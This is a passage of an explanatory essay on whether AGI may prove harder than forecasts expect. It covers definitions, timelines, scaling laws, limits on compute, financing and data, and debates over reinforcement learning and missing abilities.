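# Whether AGI may prove harder than expected, and what that implies for research strategy

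## What it means for AGI to be harder than expected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. OpenAI's charter uses similar wording, as does the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). No one can say with confidence when such a system will exist, but many forecasts assume that today's methods will be enough to build it, given more computing power and steady refinement. AGI is harder than expected if that assumption is wrong, or if today's methods are enough but take longer than the forecasts suppose.

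### Rival definitions of AGI

People have never agreed on what the term covers. A survey from two decades ago already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Hardly anyone disputed what the model had done; the argument was over whether it counted. Sarma and colleagues sort the definitions now in use into eight groups, of which these five matter most for reading forecasts:

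| Milestone | What the system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion (the definition above) | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across the core domains of cognition |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
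| Transformative AI | Change the economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution |

The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, asking about the full automation of labor instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved the median answer by 69 years. Cognitive definitions also vary in strictness. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, splits cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychologists' tests of people to produce a single score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both were particularly weak at long-term memory storage. Both models are now well behind the frontier. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a less strict definition, which requires roughly the performance of the median human on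 most cognitive tasks.

By some of these standards AGI may already exist. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there," and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither statement came with a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), thinks the first large language models already qualified because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The stricter economic definition requires evidence about most kinds of work, and a brilliant result in mathematics supplies only a little of it.

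The threshold for AGI can be useful even if it is blurry. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but they were right to plan for poor visibility before they started climbing.

### Timelines

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or another stated milestone, arrives. Most timelines are lopsided because AGI can't arrive in the past but might arrive next year or in a hundred years. The distribution tends to rise steeply, peak early and have a long tail to the right.

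A single number describes that shape poorly, so forecasters use several. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of that year. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved the forecast earlier, but its shape is typical.

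Confusing the mode with the median can exaggerate a delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, criticizes several newspapers for comparing the group's earlier mode, or most likely year, with a median from its newer work. The group had moved its dates later, but by less than that comparison implied.

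### Current methods and the scaling law

Most of today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that use a design called the transformer. Such a network has a huge number of connection strengths, or weights, and training adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, explains how developers turn such a network into a useful system.

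Developers begin with pretraining. They train a network to predict billions or trillions of examples of human text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, which researchers call a verifiable reward. Finally, developers let the model use more computing power on each answer by writing out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought," first. This makes each answer more expensive but lets the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

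Scaling means improving these methods mainly by adding computing power, data and money. The case for it rests on scaling laws, which are measured regularities linking a model's error to the resources that went into training it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's error, or loss. C is computing power, though model size or the amount of data can take its place. L∞ is a floor that scaling does not get below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each time C doubles, the error above the floor shrinks by the same fraction.

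That fraction is small. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that α was about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data, figures that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces. Doubling the size of a model therefore cuts its loss by about 5%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 6%.

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures its error, but not its abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the link between loss and ability is not always predictable, and that on some tasks lower loss doesn't mean better performance. If the mix of training data stays fixed, though, models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even when their designs differ. Forecasting a date for AGI from a loss curve still requires an estimate of how loss translates into ability, which scaling laws don't provide.

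### The date that counts as expected

AGI is harder than expected if it arrives later than the date predicted by extrapolating current methods. To get that date, a forecaster extends the recent growth in inputs, assumes that the returns to those inputs will continue, and calculates when AI would reach the milestone.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year. Better hardware multiplies the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. More efficient algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying the three factors gives roughly 11, which they round down to ten. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that other published estimates are higher.

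This baseline includes algorithmic progress because most of it comes from many small changes that add up. But a forecast that depends on a new idea as large as the transformer falls outside the baseline, because it no longer extrapolates from current methods.

The newest extrapolation, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), makes the aggressive forecast that AI able to replace a leading company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027. That milestone is narrower than AGI, but the same forecasters expect much broader automation to follow quickly.

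A forecaster's full distribution over timelines covers more outcomes than this baseline. A long right tail, like the one in Kokotajlo's distribution, already includes cases where something goes slower than the trend. "Harder than expected" is a claim about how much probability belongs in that tail.

### Four ways for AGI to be harder

The scaling law offers a convenient way to separate the possibilities. Suppose that reaching AGI meant cutting the error above the floor by some factor k, and that effective compute grew at a steady rate g (the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor). The wait in years would be:

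t = ln k / (α × g)

This is a toy model, since nobody knows what level of error corresponds to AGI, or whether any does. But it shows what each kind of difficulty would change. With round values of α = 0.1 and k = 2, halving the excess error requires about a thousand times more effective compute, which takes three years at tenfold growth a year.

#### Inputs grow more slowly

In this case g falls. If spending on hardware stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at the rates above, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year, and the three-year wait would become about four and a half years. If algorithmic progress stopped too, leaving only better chips, the wait would be 17 years.

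Careful forecasts already include some slowing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) said they expected growth in training compute and human research labor to slow, and progress to slow with it, leaving aside any help from AI in doing the research. The effect on a timeline depends on when the slowdown starts. One that begins in 2029 doesn't change the probability of AGI before 2029, but it shifts probability from the years just afterward to later ones.

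#### Each unit of input buys less

Every scaling law predicts diminishing returns, so a flattening curve alone is not surprising. AGI would be harder in this sense if α turned out to be smaller at the next scale than at the last. That could happen, because researchers fit the law to a limited range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that different regimes can have different slopes. If α were 0.05 instead of 0.1, halving the excess error would take about a million times more effective compute, and the wait would double to six years.

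Increases in computing power could also bring smaller gains in ability, even if loss keeps falling as predicted. Genewein and colleagues write that progress will be slow if each equal step in ability requires another multiplication of effective compute, but that ability will grow exponentially if it is proportional to effective compute. They don't claim to know which is closer to the truth, though they note that benchmark results have recently been improving faster.

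The difficulty can also be practical. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that the main problem is the rising burden of carrying out each further step, and that scaling stays affordable only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep getting more efficient.

#### An essential ability is missing

Researchers who make this claim, called insufficiency here, think that no amount of scaling current methods will produce AGI without another major idea. They disagree about what is missing. Some say it is causal reasoning, or a "world model," an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict the results of its actions. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, argues that it is a more efficient way of learning, because a truly intelligent system should need to read far less than today's models do.

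The formula gives no answer in this case. Error could keep falling on schedule while the system still lacked the necessary ability. The wait would include the time to find the missing idea and the time to build and scale a system around it, and no curve of past progress shows how long either would take. A forecaster who thinks current methods may not be enough should have a probability distribution over arrival dates with an early peak in case they are enough and a later, lower and much wider peak in case they aren't.

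Claims that current methods lack something AGI needs are now harder to defend, because whatever is missing must be something that AI systems' existing achievements did not require. Genewein and colleagues list what these systems had done by the latest version of their report, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks.

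#### The finishing line is farther off than benchmarks suggest

Forecasters often use benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, to judge how far AI is from AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do impressively in controlled tests but worse in real conditions. Test questions leak into training data, and many tests cover only a narrow set of tasks.

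Even a well-made test can produce ambiguous results. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and scores how well it works out what to do. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. According to the AGI Society, the organizers caution against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

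Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that benchmark success never amounted to general intelligence, which they take to mean flexible competence in new situations. They also reject definitions of AGI in terms of economic work. Someone who prefers an economic definition can set aside this second point and still accept the first, because a system can pass a test about a job without being able to do the job.

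If AGI is harder than expected, k in the toy formula is larger than people thought. If AGI requires two halvings of the excess error instead of one, it arrives in six years instead of three, even if progress doesn't slow down. This delays every date on a timeline, including the earliest ones, which a slowdown starting several years from now would not affect.

#### A case that fits two descriptions

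Some obstacles fit more than one category. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the stock of high-quality public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. This can accurately be described either as slower growth in data or as diminishing returns to computing power, since extra chips would have little new text to work on and would reduce error by a smaller amount.

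The same remedy would work under either one. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, through simulation and by acting in the real world. The RAND researchers consider it an open question whether such data can fully replace human text.

### Delays that don't make AGI harder

Slow adoption is especially easy to confuse with difficulty in building AGI. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it. Businesses and consumers then adopt it widely, and eventually it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Computer scientists usually forecast the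 first stage and economists the last, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be correct. AGI exists once a system can do most economically valuable work, whether or not employers have started to use it that way.

If governments or companies deliberately paused development, AGI would come later, but the delay wouldn't show that it was harder to build. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown." On a chart of training compute, a pause can look the same as a shortage. To tell them apart, an outside observer has to find out whether developers wanted more computing power and couldn't get it, or had it and chose not to use it.

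Being more uncertain about when AGI will arrive is different from expecting it to be harder. Two forecasters could both have a median of 2035, one with an 80% interval from 2032 to 2040 and the other from 2028 to 2070. The second is less sure and gives more weight to both very early and very late dates. Evidence that AGI is harder should instead move probability from early dates to late ones. Ord's argument for planning on a broad distribution depends on this kind of uncertainty and does not require AGI to be hard.

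### RAND's two questions and three camps

Sarma and colleagues call the dispute over current methods "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting," and they split it into the questions of whether the present trend will continue and whether it will lead to AGI. A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second, expecting models to keep improving with scale but still stop short of general intelligence.

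Those who answer yes to both point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason to expect them to fail at any particular size. They take the breadth of models' abilities as a sign that the models are learning something general. Doubters reply that human text is finite, that models struggle with problems unlike those in their training, and that fluent language doesn't prove understanding. The most skeptical add that current systems lack the creativity to design their successors, so people have to make the breakthrough.

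The RAND researchers think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such runs to improve benchmark scores, so better scores alone would do little to settle the disagreement. It would help to see whether the resulting models can handle tasks that are really new to them.

Slower inputs and weaker returns are reasons to doubt that the trend will continue, and a missing ability is a reason to doubt that it leads to AGI. The possibility that AGI requires more progress than expected fits this scheme less well, because someone can believe that the trend will continue and lead to AGI but think that others have underestimated how far it has to go.

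Sarma and colleagues describe three camps based on these disagreements and others about how fast AI will spread and how fast it will improve after AGI. They present the camps as ideal types, and many experts hold views from more than one.

Scaling maximalists answer yes to both questions. They expect current designs, with more computing power and growing help from AI with the research, to produce AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. They expect better algorithms to contribute, but most of the progress to come from added computing power. The report's example of someone with this view is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

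Paradigm shift advocates think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a sound foundation but not enough by itself. They range from people who expect a few well-aimed innovations to close the gap by the 2030s or 2040s to people who see fundamental limits and expect AGI in the 2050s or later. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is toward the later end. The RAND researchers also count Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, among the paradigm shift advocates. He argues that models which generate text one piece at a time can't reach human-level intelligence, and has proposed a design that learns abstract representations of the world by observing it.

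Economic skeptics may agree with either of the other camps about the technology, but they doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, because that would also require robots, regulatory approval, reorganized companies and public consent. They expect the transformation in the 2040s or later. Their view is about adoption, so it could be right even if AGI is no harder to build than expected.

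These camps are less tied to particular dates than they seem, because someone can believe that AGI requires a missing idea and still expect it soon. LeCun is as firm as anyone that current language models can't get there, yet in 2024 he estimated that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and warned that it could take much longer. That range overlaps with the scaling maximalists' forecasts.

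## Slower growth in computing power, money and data

Effective compute has grown quickly because developers keep adding computing power and finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. Both kinds of growth could slow, and each further multiplication of effective compute could also produce a smaller gain in capability.

### What drives effective compute

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI last updated on November 5, reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by only 49% a year since 2023.

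Some of that money has paid for longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of a frontier run has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, and developers will reach that limit around 2027 if the trend holds. After that, they will need even more chips to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

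Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives the same threefold yearly gain as Genewein and colleagues. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different method and estimate 3.5 times, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

A simple example shows how much a slowdown could matter. If computing power grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor a, the time needed to multiply effective compute by G is:

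t = ln G / (ln c + ln a)

| Computing power, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 2.8 years |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 3.4 years |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 4.6 years |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 2.25× | 8.5 years |

If annual growth in computing power falls from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.5, as it roughly would if spending stopped growing, any fixed gain takes about 1.65 times as long. If annual efficiency growth also falls to a factor of 1.5, the same gain takes about 3 times as long as at the original rates.

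The second drop adds more delay than the first, and it depends on the disputed assumption that algorithmic progress is limited by experiments rather than by good ideas. Researchers find better algorithms partly by training many trial models, so a company that is short of chips can run fewer experiments. If the assumption holds, a shortage of computing power slows algorithmic progress as well as growth in computing power.

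### Chip production and power

For a while, a few companies can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's.

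The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but this additional slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Once the leading companies have used up their room to expand, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, even after allowing for better chips. That spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Four more doublings would bring it to about 16% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI itself starts to accelerate the economy dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even flat spending would add to the stock of chips for years.

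Construction time also slows growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a central estimate that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Companies can buy up to $1 billion worth of chips in about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build. An investment of $300 billion would probably require new chip factories, which take four or five years to build. Investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for a larger one, so longer waits delay every later project. On the earlier trend, a company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits push that to about 2035.

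Some of those lead times now look too long. The same article forecast Meta's Hyperion data center for late 2029 or 2030. On its November dashboard, Epoch AI projects that by January 2028 Hyperion will have the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than twice that of the largest data center known today. Companies can also protect their training runs for a year or two by moving chips to them from other work.

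Data centers also need electricity. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to New York state's consumption. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, but large American power plants have historically taken two to six. Developers therefore have to secure power well before they know how much they will need.

### Who pays for it

In June 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion that year, mainly on AI data centers. *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026) reported that the companies had at first used their own cash but were increasingly relying on outside investors. Alphabet was selling $80 billion of its shares to help pay for the expansion, and Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds in March. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that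 capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

Borrowing can cover the difference for as long as lenders expect revenue to catch up. So far, Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by the following May, while its spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used the company as a test case and found that investors had lent nearly $50 billion for its expansion. Larger firms guaranteed most of this debt. Broadcom, which helps make some of Anthropic's chips and profits when Anthropic uses more of them, agreed to absorb much of the loss on $30 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. But investors also lent $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75%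 on most of the protected debt. The article concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

Conditions worsened in the fall. Interest rates had risen late in the summer, and on November 5, after Democrats won the midterm elections, investors sold AI shares heavily, fearing that opposition to data centers would delay construction. Nishant and Valetkevitch (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, reported that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had reached a record. CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value in a month. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity due to open in 2028. By November 25 the Nasdaq had briefly fallen 20% from its recent high, and Anthropic's shares were trading below their listing price.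 The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) quotes an analyst at the bank MUFG who blamed higher interest rates for weakening confidence in how companies are financing the expansion.

These threats are easy to overestimate. If new capacity is growing 2.5 times a year, losing 30% of one year's additions sets the trend back by about five months. In an online discussion titled *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, one participant guesses that even if the bubble bursts, the computing power available for models in 2031 might still be a third of an optimistic projection. At fourfold yearly growth, that is less than a year's delay. A lasting fall in the growth rate would be much more serious, because the delay would keep getting longer. Companies are unlikely to choose slower growth while customers want more than they can supply. Axios' *AI's compute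 wars* (2026) reported that in April even record capital spending was not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower growth in computing power might affect AI's abilities. They measure ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure for software tasks.

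Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective training compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by computing power. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much the experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in computing power therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments, as in the last row of the table above. Given that time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons.

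The researchers checked part of this by comparing models that share a training method but differ in size, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models trained with ten times more compute had time horizons nearly three times longer, and the trend was similar in both families. It flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, which the researchers treat as weak evidence of diminishing returns.

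Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power, in which growth slows after about 2028. On that projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend predicts. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. When the researchers allowed for them, the delay to week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

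This forecast's dates are already outdated because it assumes that time horizons double every seven months, and they have doubled about twice as fast since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that at the faster pace models would have six-month horizons by early 2028. METR still measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that pace, AI would be able to do month-long tasks before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts. The model's logic still applies to harder milestones, but time horizons began growing faster without a matching jump in computing power, which is evidence against strict proportionality between the growth of the two. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speedup partly to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small fraction of training compute.

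### Ord on reinforcement learning

That head start may have been a one-time gain. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (late 2025), Ord argues that reinforcement learning turns computing power into ability very inefficiently, and that developers could tolerate this inefficiency only because they started from almost nothing.

The argument begins with two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show how accuracy on a mathematics competition rises with computing power. When the model gets about 100 times more computing power to think about each answer, its score rises from about 20% to 80%. When developers use about 100 times more for reinforcement learning, it rises only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more computing power for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later model o3 fits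 the pattern, improving from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. Earlier studies had estimated that a model needs about 1,000 times more thinking to match the benefit of 100 times more training. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does for the same gain, so one more step of that size would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

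Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the cost of pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only about a tenth. But once the two cost the same, as xAI suggested was true of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase raises the total nearly tenfold. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains ran out. Developers would then have to rely on letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. This would slow progress without stopping it. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, discusses the claim that the push from growing computing power will be half as strong.

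### Later evidence on reinforcement learning

The 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points read from charts whose original version had no numbers on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this objection, though it agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve a model's answers. It also questions how long the extra cost lasts, because the price of reaching a given level of ability seems to fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, a model in April 2025 needed about 43 million tokens, or pieces of text, to score 27%. By December a newer model needed about 5 million. If prices kept falling 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it could cost $500 two years later.

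Better training methods can also change the curve that Ord measured. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time comparing them. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the computing power for reinforcement learning, C, increases:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

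R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Most of the choices that researchers argue about changed only the steepness, but a few raised the ceiling. For example, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. For the best combination of methods, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run accurately predicted the results at 100,000 hours.

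This weakens Ord's case but doesn't overturn it. The poor slope in 2024 may have reflected poor methods, and OpenAI had little reason to economize while reinforcement learning was such a small part of its costs. But Khatri and colleagues' curve still has a ceiling for any given model and set of training problems. One way to raise that ceiling is to start with a bigger model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, notes that a much larger model in the same study matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. But a bigger model needs more pretraining, which is again subject to the limits on chips, money and text.

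*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found that the gains are less predictable outside the material a model trains on. The researchers trained two mid-sized models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell. After training, one model used an average of 2.66 different strategies across repeated attempts at a question, down from 3.24. On many benchmarks, especially in mathematics, the trained model was more likely to succeed on its first try but solved fewer problems in total when given 1,024 tries. On a planning task that the original model almost never solved, it improved on both measures. Reinforcement learning seems to make a model use some strategies more than others, which helps when the task needs those strategies. The researchers also found that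 how well early results predicted later ones varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

These experiments used models far smaller than the frontier, where progress has not slowed in the way Ord's argument might suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models were improving two to three times faster than earlier models on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, a slightly faster rise than the average since reasoning models appeared. The index doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better pretraining, so Ord could still be right about reinforcement learning, even though overall progress did not fade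 soon after GPT-5.

### Running out of text

Pretraining needs data as well as chips, and the supply of good human writing grows slowly. The RAND report estimates that developers will have used it up sometime between 2026 and 2032, which overlaps with the period when growth in computing power may slow. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecasting post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress equal to the six or so years of scaling after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. It also predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has already created, and models haven't reached the crucial thresholds by then, the delay could last decades.

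That conclusion holds only if all of those things go wrong together. The least certain is that human text will have no substitute. Developers already train models on large amounts of synthetic data, which AI systems produce. For example, a smaller model can learn by imitating a strong model's written solutions to problems. This is one reason the cost of a given ability falls so quickly, but Epoch AI notes that models trained heavily this way tend to be more brittle.

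The results can also depend on which model writes the training data. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger model from the Qwen family. One, a smaller Qwen model, got worse on many other subjects but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The other, from Google's Gemma family, got worse on every test outside mathematics.

Training a model to imitate a stronger one passes on what the stronger model can already do, so it doesn't show that the best model can improve by training on its own writing. Reinforcement learning offers a better reason for optimism, because automatically checking the model's answers gives it information it didn't have. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on repeated passes through about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 16 new attempts at each problem on every pass. This kind of training is limited by the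 supply of good problems with reliable checks, which are much easier to produce in mathematics and programming than in most other work.

### Whether AI research can make up the difference

All of these limits might matter less if AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave this out. In their main model, computing power is the only limit on algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, human or artificial, doesn't speed it up. They say the model applies only until AI-driven software research can sustain its own acceleration, if that ever happens.

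There are signs that AI is starting to contribute to AI research. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expected substantial automation of this research once time horizons reached tens of hours, a range the best models have now entered. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend much past one-month tasks, because automated research could speed up progress and limits on computing power could slow it down.

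An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper adds research labor to the model, using estimates from OpenAI, where staff numbers were growing about 1.6-fold a year. In that version, if computing power grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 4-fold, effective research labor would have to grow about 12-fold a year to keep time horizons on their old path. No company could hire people that fast. The number of AI agents could conceivably grow that fast, but spending on them is a poor measure of how much useful research they do, and they run on the same scarce chips.

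The estimate also assumes that extra labor can substitute for missing experiments. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small ones and waste less computing power on mistakes. But if an idea's value becomes clear only in a very large training run, even a million AI researchers would have to wait for the run to finish.

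## Abilities that current methods may lack

More chips, money and text will bring AGI only if current methods can produce it, and several leading researchers doubt they can. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun, who said before leaving Meta in 2025, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said AI is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers." Sutskever's claim is milder, because the research he describes might improve today's models rather than replace them.

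People who expect scaling to be enough can point to how well it has worked. Even Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that in April 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI predicted "extremely significant improvements in the medium term."

Critics have named several abilities that AI systems might never gain through scaling, including learning from little experience, continuing to learn on the job, succeeding at tasks that can't be checked automatically, choosing good questions, and predicting the physical world. The evidence differs a great deal from one ability to the next.

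### ARC-AGI, a supposed barrier that fell

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. According to the competition report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), solving the puzzles takes only "core knowledge," such as the idea of an object and simple arithmetic, which children usually have before age four.

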